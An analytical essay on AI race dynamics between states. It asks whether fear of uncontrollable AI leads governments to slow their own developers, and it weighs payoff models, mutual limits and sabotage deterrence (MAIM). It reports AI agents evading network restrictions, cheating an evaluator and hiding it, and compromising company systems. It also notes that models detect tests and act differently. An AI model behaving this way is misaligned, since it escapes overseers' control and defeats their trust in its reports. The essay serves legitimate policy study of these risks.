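# Does fear of uncontrollable AI restrain a state's own project or only its rivals'?

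## What are the two fears, and what counts as restraint?

States, above all the United States and China, are competing over artificial intelligence (AI), and the debate about it involves two different fears. A government may fear that its rival will pull far ahead and use the lead to dominate, which is a reason to push its own developers faster. It may also fear that someone, including one of its own companies, will build a system that nobody can control, which is at least some reason to slow those developers down. Whether any government acts on that second reason is hard to establish, since officials can voice the fear and then apply it only to their rivals.

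Talk of an AI race is now common in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches competent people at most mental tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that such a race carries three dangers: one's own side may lose, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI altogether. Earlier arms races also carried the first two dangers, but the risk of losing control to the weapon itself is new.

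A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at any given time. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in almost all strategically important fields. Many writers expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with little or no human direction.

### One scenario for each fear

Rival dominance means that another state gains a decisive military or economic advantage through AI that it does control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, sketch what the military form might look like. In their example, a state's AI makes the ocean "transparent", so that its navy knows where every nuclear submarine is, and also finds every mobile missile launcher on land. The AI then helps design a missile defense that can stop any missiles that survive a first strike.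 The other state loses the ability to retaliate that kept it safe, even though the AI does what its owners want.

It is doubtful that AI could ever do this. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable an arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. But a government can act on a fear even if the threat is technically far-fetched. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. A government with only this fear has reason to stop its rival's program but not its own, which it would see as the remedy.

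Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter on a large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the science, defines it more strictly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, an AI would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

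One example is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. A laboratory builds an AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies. Even if the copies speed up progress only tenfold, a decade of development fits into a year, which is too fast for people to follow. The safeguards on the first generation are only partly reliable, and nobody can test the later stages without running the risk that the test is meant to guard against. At some point the systems doing the research pursue an aim that their makers never intended, and no one can switch them off. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default result of a recursion run at full speed under the safeguards they knew in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, other experts think such outcomes implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary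 capabilities or because monitoring will catch problems in time.

People can also lose control of AI gradually. Companies and armies hand over one decision after another because anyone who declines falls behind, until the people nominally in charge cannot take the decisions back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and treats it separately from the active kind, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Limits on frontier development mainly address the active kind, so a government that wanted to prevent the passive kind would need rules about where people may rely on AI.

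In February 2026 the same report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. People stopped the agents, so the episode falls well short of the demanding definition. But the panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*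 (2026), says that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

### Why losing control is a symmetrical danger

OpenAI's agents damaged OpenAI itself, which matters more for relations between states than the scale of the incident. The damage is a small example of how the danger of uncontrolled AI differs from the danger of a rival's victory, since a system that no one controls also endangers the country that built it.

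If a state's rival builds superintelligence, the state faces domination if the rival keeps control of it, and a runaway system, along with everyone else, if the rival loses control. Delaney observes that for China the second outcome of an American program would be no better than the first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a game-theoretic argument against racing, likewise treats the two outcomes of a Chinese program as equally bad for the United States. So a state that fears domination already wants its rival's program to stop, and fear of losing control only strengthens that wish.

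A state's own AI program can bring an advantage if it succeeds or disaster if it fails, and a government that thinks only about its rival will see just the advantage. Fear of losing control can therefore change what a state has reason to do with its own program, whereas it mostly confirms what the state already wanted for its rivals' programs. This is why a government's treatment of its own developers is much better evidence of that fear than its warnings about anyone else's.

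But the symmetry applies only to the harm, not to how likely each side is to cause it. A government that believes its own engineers are careful and its rival's are reckless may cite loss of control as a reason to win the race. A government may also recognize the danger of its own project and accept it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control.

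Some losses of control would also hurt some countries more than others. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, distinguish "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction, from a "bounded" kind that people can contain, perhaps with great effort and expense. Extinction would harm every country equally. A bounded failure could cripple one country's infrastructure and leave its rival nearly untouched, and the country that built the AI might not be the one that suffers most.

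### What "a state's own project" means when companies build the models

The theory is about states, but private companies build most frontier models. Delaney treats China and the United States as single decision-makers for simplicity, calling this a somewhat accurate model of China but conceding that many independent companies make the key decisions in the United States. It makes sense to count all frontier AI development under a state's jurisdiction as its own project, including private work that it can permit, fund or restrict. Rivals already seem to see private work this way. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) quote research which found that Chinese military analysts reacting to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently linked the company's capabilities to American state power.

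A government has several ways to slow such a project, and they differ a good deal in force:

- **Law and licensing.** A statute can forbid a practice or make it conditional on tests, and a licensing rule can keep a model off the market until an official approves it. A company cannot decline either one and stay in business legally.
- **Procurement.** A government can refuse to buy from developers that skip safety tests. Patell and Guest mention American defense awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, contracts of this size buy attention but hardly obedience.
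- **Funding.** Grants, tax relief and state investment can come with conditions, or stop.
- **Energy and chips.** Training needs large data centers, so permits for power and construction give officials a hold on the pace. Chips give them another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an American crash program might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to channel AI chips to one site. A government that can steer chips toward a project can in principle steer them away from one.

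Informal pressure also works sometimes. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI initially offered its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request.

Restraint by the state does not include what a company does on its own initiative, such as pausing training because its staff are alarmed, even though the pause slows the state's project. Nor does it include delays that occur because a country's laboratories cannot get enough chips.

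### A scale of restraint

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a strategy in which the United States would show that it will not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, even if it comes to possess AI that would let it do so. A state could show that kind of restraint while building AI as fast as it can. Here, restraint concerns the building itself, and it comes in four steps.

The lowest step of restraint is a statement of concern, which requires almost nothing of a government. The second is disclosure or voluntary testing. Disclosure belongs here even if a law compels it, because the developer can carry on after reporting what it is doing. The third is binding testing or approval, where a developer that refuses or fails may not proceed. The highest is a limit on training or capability growth, which holds back even a developer that has passed every test.

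The steps rank measures by how much a state gives up, which is only a rough guide to how much safety it gets. Safety also depends heavily on the stage at which a rule applies. Even a rule that seems strict, such as requiring approval before public release, would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke out during training and evaluation. Nor would it prevent recursive self-improvement inside a laboratory that had released nothing.

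It matters just as much whom a measure binds. The table gives the kind of measure that belongs in each position.

| Step | Own developers | The rival | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement of concern | Warning about laboratories at home | Warning about the rival's laboratories | Joint declaration |
| 2. Disclosure or voluntary testing | Safety reports; tests that companies may decline | Demand that the rival disclose its test results | Exchange of incident reports |
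| 3. Binding testing or approval | Domestic safety mandate | Tests that the rival's models must pass before sale in the state's market | Agreed tests, with a way to check them |
| 4. Limits on training or capability | Unilateral slowdown | Export controls on chips; sabotage | Mutual limits |

A domestic safety mandate is a legal safety duty that a state places on its own developers. In a unilateral slowdown, a state delays or limits its own frontier development without a matching step by its rival. Under mutual limits, two or more states accept restrictions at the same time. Export controls stop a state's firms from selling specified goods abroad, here chiefly AI chips and the machines that make them. A government that cuts off its rival's chips but requires nothing of its own developers behaves exactly as it would if it feared only rival dominance.

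### Which measures count as evidence

Even a strict rule on a state's own developers may have nothing to do with losing control. Governments also regulate AI because criminals might use it to hack, because they want to censor what chatbots say, because data centers push up electricity prices, or because an established company wants a rule that keeps newcomers out. A measure is evidence for the fear of losing control only if it is aimed at that danger. One test is whether the rule would still have a point if no person ever misused an AI model. A requirement to test whether a model resists shutdown would still have a point, but a requirement to screen its political answers would not, however long it delayed a release.

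The American interventions of 2026 show how one rule can serve several aims. Before its request to OpenAI, the government had directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over what Hiscott and colleagues describe as national security concerns around cyber capabilities. Restricting a model that is good at hacking keeps it from criminals and foreign intelligence services. It also limits the damage the model could do if it acted undirected, since an AI agent would use the same skills to escape containment that a hacker uses to break into a system. Judged only by its stated reason, the directive is weak evidence that the government feared losing control of AI. The evidence would be stronger if officials had also tested what the models do when nobody tells them to attack.

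Some texts make the job easier by explicitly mentioning loss of control. Stix and colleagues found it in California's Senate Bill 53, among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify and report; in the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, as a risk to assess and mitigate; and in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. But the term may be defined broadly. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which, read literally, could cover many ordinary malfunctions.

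A government's motives are hardest to read after an actual incident. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the UN panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about runaway AI, and that ordinary corporate liability is the better answer. The panel acknowledges that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but it considers the agents' goals the more serious problem. Either reading would support ordering AI companies to tighten network security, so such an order would not reveal whether the government feared uncontrollable AI or careless management.

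## When does fear of losing control make it rational to slow one's own project?

A government that sincerely feared losing control of AI might still race, because if it slowed down, its rival might finish first, and a rival's runaway system would be just as dangerous as its own. So before drawing conclusions from what governments do, it helps to know how strong the fear must be for slowing down to be rational, and what other factors matter. We can answer much of this with simple arithmetic.

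### A small model of the choice

Suppose two states are building superintelligence, and whichever finishes first determines the outcome for both. A state's payoff is 1 if it finishes first and keeps control of its system, and v, a number between 0 and 1, if its rival does. If the first to finish loses control, both states get 0.

The state can race or slow down. Let w_f be its chance of finishing first if it goes fast, and w_s its chance if it goes slowly. It loses control of its own system with probability r_f when fast and r_s when slow, and the rival loses control of its system with probability r_r. The expected scores are:

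Racing = w_f(1 − r_f) + (1 − w_f)(1 − r_r)v

Slowing = w_s(1 − r_s) + (1 − w_s)(1 − r_r)v

The first half of each line covers a safe win by the state, and the second half covers a safe win by the rival.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the method. Racing gives the state a 70% chance of finishing first, and slowing gives it 40%. Its risk of losing control of its own AI is 20% if it races and 5% if it slows, and the rival's risk is 30% either way. The state values its own safe win at 1, the rival's safe win at 0.3, and loss of control by either side at 0. Racing then scores 0.56 + 0.063 = 0.623, and slowing scores 0.38 + 0.126 = 0.506. The state therefore races, even though its government believes there is a 20% chance of losing control of what it builds.

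The break-even risk is the probability of losing control of its own AI at which a state does equally well by racing and by slowing. Setting the two scores equal and solving for r_f gives:

Break-even risk = 1 − [w_s(1 − r_s) + (w_f − w_s)(1 − r_r)v] / w_f

In the example it is about 0.37. So officials who tolerate a double-digit chance of disaster, as Hendrycks and colleagues feared some would, may be acting on this calculation rather than out of fanaticism.

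The break-even risk is so high because slowing unilaterally makes the state only slightly safer. If the state races, the chance that somebody loses control is 23% (0.7 × 0.2 for the state plus 0.3 × 0.3 for the rival). If it slows, the chance is still 20%, because a less careful rival now usually finishes first. Slowing therefore reduces the risk by 3 percentage points while lowering the state's chance of winning by 30.

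### What moves the break-even risk

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change | Racing | Slowing | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.506 | 0.37 |
| Rival's safe win is worth 0 | 0.560 | 0.380 | 0.46 |
| Rival's safe win is worth 0.8 | 0.728 | 0.716 | 0.22 |
| Rival's safe win is worth 1 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.16 |
| Secure lead: 65% chance of finishing first even when slow | 0.623 | 0.691 | 0.10 |

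The value of v depends on both how friendly the rival is and how bad a loss of control would be. The worse the catastrophe, the less it seems to matter who wins, and the closer v comes to 1. For example, if victory scores 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −9, then v is 0.8 on a scale from 0 (catastrophe) to 1 (victory). The row where v equals 1 therefore describes a government that cares only about avoiding catastrophe. Even that government would race if it estimated its own risk at below 16%, because it would rather finish first than let a more careless rival do so.

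A secure lead lowers the break-even risk more than any change in v. With a 65% chance of winning even at the slower pace, the state should slow down once the risk from its own AI passes 10%. If a government says that it has a commanding lead and that it must not slow down, both statements can be true on these numbers only if it thinks its own AI is fairly safe.

States can change pace during a race, though the example treats it as one decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. Since the danger comes from the leader's capability, the leader can reduce it by stopping, whatever the follower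 does. In the cautious version of the game, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

Whether self-interested players act cautiously depends on the level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh consider strategies that respond only to the current state of the race. Among these, they find that racing is the only stable pattern when risk is low, and caution is the only stable pattern when it is high. At intermediate levels both are stable, so two pairs of rivals with the same fears could behave quite differently.

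Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why even a terrible catastrophe might not deter everyone. Since a runaway AI harms both states alike, that harm appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. The same holds in the small model if all its risks equal some number r. Racing then beats slowing by (w_f − w_s)(1 − r)(1 − v), which is positive whenever v and r are below 1.

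Tan's result depends on the assumption that a state cannot make the outcome safer by standing aside, because its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. This may be true in the last days of a race, but it is a poor assumption when years of extra safety work are still possible. Fear restrains a state to the extent that holding back would reduce the danger.

### Competition also sets the risk

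So far the risk of racing has been fixed at 20%, but it depends on how much safety work people choose to skip, and they make that choice with their competitors in mind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because safety work slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level.

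A team's own safe win is worth 1 to it and a disaster 0. Another team's safe win is worth 1 minus "enmity", so enmity equals 1 − v above. In the model, each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

With two teams, maximum enmity and a capability range of 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 0% when teams know no capabilities, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. Adding teams usually increases the danger. With five teams at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 80% even when no team knows any capabilities.

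Information does harm here because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that slightly less safety will decide the race. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. A leader 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy (an enmity of 1) therefore accepts an 80% chance of disaster. The leader can be completely careful only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

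Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect the outcome. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. In the small model, this means that a state's chance of winning falls steeply when it slows. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, since skipping a safety measure raises a state's chance of winning by more. Public information about capabilities adds to the danger only in highly decisive races. In less decisive ones, it makes the race safer than when each state knows only its own capability, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less hard.

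States often misjudge how far ahead or behind their rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 Washington had learned that the Soviets had 4, against 40 American ones. A government can have reasonable views about the danger of a technology and still race because it has badly misjudged its rival.

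### What refusing mutual limits reveals

If both states slow down so that each has a 5% risk, and the first state still has a 70% chance of finishing first, its score rises to about 0.75. That is higher than it can get at either speed by acting alone. The rival's score also rises, from about 0.38 to 0.48, if it values the outcomes in the same way.

A state can fear losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down alone, so an observer can infer very little from that refusal. If the state also refuses mutual limits that it could verify, it must have a reason other than that fear.

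Officials may think racing is no riskier than going slowly. If they put every risk at 5%, the race and the mutual slowdown both score 0.75, and they have no reason to accept the inconvenience of a treaty.

Another reason is that they want to keep their lead. The example assumed that mutual limits would preserve it, but real limits might not. Even so, the state does better under the limits than in the race as long as its chance of finishing first stays above about 51%, so a leader with these beliefs should accept a deal that takes away nearly its whole lead. If it refuses, it either values victory more than in the example or fears catastrophe less. A bargain can also compensate one side for what it gives up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that needs no outside enforcement, in which the laggard renounces one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

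Reasonable distrust can also keep a state from complying with an agreement to slow down. Suppose the state would finish first 90% of the time if it secretly raced against a rival that kept its word. If the rival complies, the state scores 0.7485 by cheating and 0.7505 by complying, which is nearly a tie. If the rival cheats, the state scores 0.623 by cheating too, but only 0.506 by complying. It should therefore comply only if it is about 98% sure that the rival is complying too.

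The confidence a state needs in its rival before it will keep a bargain is very sensitive to fear. If the state's risk from racing is 30% instead of 20%, the confidence it needs drops from 98% to about 34%. It still will not slow down alone, since the break-even risk is 37%. So a fear too weak to make a state slow down by itself may be enough to make it keep a bargain.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), argues that mutual restraint is stable only when the added danger of accelerating outweighs the gain from accelerating while one's rival does not. That gain is an extra chance of being first, which is worth more the wider the gap between first and second place. If the gain exceeds the danger, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would prefer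 that neither did. Even if the danger outweighs the gain, mutual racing also remains stable, because a country will still accelerate if it expects its rival to.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate separately when a state should join a pause and when it should pause alone. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that a state should join a pause if losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. For a state to pause while its rival races on, the ratio would have to be about 8.9. A government that puts the ratio between those figures will reject a unilateral pause but should accept a mutual one. Many worried officials probably fall within that wide range.

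The calculation changes a little if the alternative to racing is an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risk of catastrophe needed to make such an agreement stable depends on how bad catastrophe would be compared with how good victory would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk is enough. If the two are equal, it takes 50%. A reader replied that individual leaders might value victory more highly than the essay assumes, because superintelligence could let them live more or less forever. If so, they may accept risks that make no sense for their country.

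A government's fear can also be tested without a treaty, because many precautions delay a project only slightly. In the example, a precaution is worth taking alone if it lowers the chance of finishing first by less than about 1.2 percentage points for each point of risk it removes. The full slowdown exceeds that limit, at 2 points for each point of risk, but a few weeks of testing before a dangerous training run might fall well below it. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both unilaterally and with others, and the arithmetic supports this. A government that is afraid but unwilling to slow down alone should still require its own developers to take precautions that cause little delay, and if it won't, it is hard to believe that it is very afraid.

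### Does racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes the more ambitious claim that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of a race tend to, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that under these assumptions a race would be ruinous in several ways.

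A decisive advantage from AI would make losing control both worse and more likely. An AI that could overwhelm any army would threaten its makers if it escaped their control. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped so fast that rivals had no time to catch up or intervene, and the winner would then have equally little time to work out how to control the system.

A race could also start a war, since a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is implausible given the data centers it needs. Or the rival might not attack because it expects to win, but then the race is close and neither side has a lead it could use to work on safety.

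Finally, a state that won the race and kept control of its AI would hand enormous power to whoever ran the project. An American victory could therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

Assuming that the winner gains a decisive advantage lowers v, because defeat now means subjection, but it also raises the state's own risk of losing control. Even setting v to 0 raises the break-even risk only from 37% to 46%. If a sudden jump in capability makes losing control more likely than not, racing is therefore irrational even under that assumption. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and without an estimate nobody can say whether a state's risk is above or below the break-even level.

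In their own example, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The United States counts the second outcome as a disaster even if China keeps control. They accept that a state concerned with its own survival would build superintelligence anyway.

War makes a bigger difference. In the small model, racing would lose its advantage if it carried about a 19% chance of a war as bad as losing control and slowing carried none. Concentration of power would make slowing the better choice only if it reduced the value of the state's own safe victory from 1 to 0.35, barely better than a safe victory for its rival. The officials who would hold the new power might not see its concentration as a loss.

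So the argument does not show that a state should slow down alone, and Katzke and Futerman do not say that it should. They argue that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. That follows from their payoffs, under which a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But the payoffs assume that racing against a restrained rival turns out very badly for the racer. In the earlier example, where cheating was nearly as good as complying, the required confidence was 98%. Imperfect verification is enough only if both governments already believe that a secret project would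 endanger the cheater almost as much as everyone else, and it is unclear whether they do.

### How beliefs break the symmetry

Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs about it for later work. But governments act on their own beliefs, some of which give them reason to race.

Confidence in one's own engineers is the most natural of these. A government can inspect its own laboratories, read their test results and order changes, none of which it can easily do abroad. A country that is ahead may also have more time for safety work. The confidence therefore has some basis, but if it is wrong, it can lead a government to race when slowing down would be better. Suppose officials put their own risk at 10% when it is really 40%. They will expect a score of 0.693 from racing but get 0.483, less than they would have got by slowing down.

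There are good reasons to think that officials who trust their own engineers to handle AI more safely could be wrong. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior. They also warn that apparent success in making AI safe could breed complacency, as decades without nuclear war have led people to assume that deterrence will always work. OpenAI's runaway agents came from one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. And officials in Beijing can reason about Chinese engineers just as officials in Washington reason about American ones, but at most one of the two governments can be right that its own engineers are safer.

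The belief that a rival is reckless has some theoretical support, because a state that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up, whereas a highly hostile one may take the risk while still behind. Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to overtake it.

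In Tan's analysis, a state that thinks it is more likely than its rival to build a safe system has an extra incentive to deploy first. That incentive equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of building a safe system. The greater the catastrophe the state fears, the more it wants to hurry, so fear of losing control speeds up its own project. Tan sees the same logic in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

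But a rival's recklessness is a weaker reason to race than it sounds. Doubling the rival's risk in the example, from 30% to 60%, raises the break-even risk only from 37% to 41%, because a rival's victory was already worth so little. The effect is larger when v is 0.8, where the break-even risk rises from 22% to 32%. More importantly, a rival's recklessness also makes mutual limits more attractive, since they would slow the rival too. Their advantage over the race grows from 0.13 to 0.15 in the example. So a government that complains about its rival's recklessness but rejects verifiable limits on both sides probably has a different main concern.

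Some officials may instead hope that the winner will solve the safety problem. Their plan is to race ahead and then use the lead to proceed cautiously. At best, a state would combine the 70% chance of winning with the 5% risk of going slowly and score 0.728, almost as much as under mutual limits, without needing anyone's consent. The plan would be better still if the first safe superintelligence could prevent later ones from going wrong, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes.

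But the plan works only if the leader has a large lead, knows that it has one, and keeps it through the sprint. Fudenberg and Koh find that pausing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built until they deploy it, since a rival can use the delay to secretly build a lead. And if the sprint relies on AI improving itself, people may lose control of it before the pause begins. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody holds a decisive advantage unless some group of people still controls the leading systems, and that an intelligence explosion makes such control less likely. They take this as a reason to modestly lower the expected benefit of racing, which seems about right, as they do not show that control would fail.

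Even a state that gets its lead and keeps control may not pause as planned. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes domination by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a prospective one, so a government that pauses gives up security now for safety later. It will face the same trade-off after the sprint, with a frightened rival close behind. A government that intends to pause could make its promise more believable by committing in advance, for instance with a law that halts training at a stated level of capability until the system passes specified tests.

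## Does the threat of sabotage restrain a state that would not restrain itself?

A government that trusts its own engineers has little reason to slow them down, but it might do so if it expected a rival to sabotage their work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues base a doctrine of deterrence on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state makes a bid for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt.

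The doctrine draws on both the fear that a rival will control superintelligence and the fear that it will lose control of it. Either outcome threatens a state's survival, so the state has a reason to act without first working out which is likelier. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that accompanied the paper in March 2025, Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a Chinese project on the verge of recursive self-improvement. They think the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on the project's data centers, whether or not Beijing could control what it was building.

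A worried state would start with espionage and covert sabotage, escalate to overt cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. The early steps require few resources, carry less risk of war, and serve as a warning to the rival that worse may follow.

MAIM assumes that fear of losing control leads a state to threaten its rivals, and that a state holds back when its rivals threaten it. One claim could be true without the other. If the second is true, a state's own project could slow down even if its leaders had no fear of their own AI.

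The first claim is plausible, though between bitter rivals the prospect of domination is already reason enough for sabotage. Fear of losing control matters more for other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics in AI Frontiers, point out that a runaway system would threaten even the allies of the state that built it. This fear also matters if no country gets far ahead, because a small gap makes domination less likely but either country could still lose control. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), put China only about six months behind the United States and thought it could probably steal American models.

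### What a threat adds to the arithmetic

Loss of control deters a racing state poorly, since it harms both sides alike. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of striking, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. If I is negligible and the chance of success is 50%, victory must be worth more than D to justify a strike. If the chance is 10%, victory must be worth more than nine times D. In Tan's AI race nobody can retaliate, so D does not affect the decision. The threat of sabotage brings back something like D, since sabotage hurts the state that races.

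But the threat of sabotage may not be enough to restrain a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. The example from the previous section, where racing scored 0.623 and slowing scored 0.506, supports their objection. If sabotage only puts the state where it would have been had it slowed down, then even with a 90% chance of sabotage, racing still scores 0.518, slightly more than slowing.

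To deter the state, sabotage must therefore cause it an extra loss, such as a wasted investment or a risk of war. If the chance of sabotage is 50%, the extra loss must be at least 0.12, where a safe win is worth 1. If the chance is 25%, it must be about 0.35.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and if it ignored every warning, others would at least know what it intended. These effects might slow the project or make it safer, but that is much less than deterring it.

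The threat of sabotage restrains a state more when it backs an agreement. In the same example, a state needed to be about 98% sure that its rival was complying before it would comply itself. Now suppose it could sabotage a cheating rival early enough to restore the agreed pace, with no harm to itself. Even if it were certain that the rival would cheat, it would do at least as well by complying as by racing if the sabotage had a 48% chance of working. Real sabotage always has some downside, so the required chance is higher. Still, the example supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that wary rivals will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that deterrence could grow into an enforceable agreement. Delaney adds that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects.

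### Would leaders believe the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would restrain such a state, chiefly because a state can deter sabotage as it deters any other attack. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would therefore be risking nuclear war if it used a cyberattack to set back an American data center, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. Washington might also mistake a sincere warning for a bluff, since, as Delaney notes, China has a history of "final warnings" that came to nothing.

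Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They expect officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, but think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A government might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

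Hendrycks and Khoja's published reply is that attitudes will change. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defense, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that the early steps require no great change of mind, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. But they do not really explain why a nuclear power would tolerate attacks on its most valuable industry. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending MAIM concedes that a state could protect its project by threatening all-out retaliation, which the reader calls plausible though destabilizing.

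So the most believable kinds of sabotage are the ones that would do the least damage. A government can easily imagine a rival hacking one of its laboratories, but it may expect to recover within weeks or months. It would fear a missile strike far more, but would also think one much less likely.

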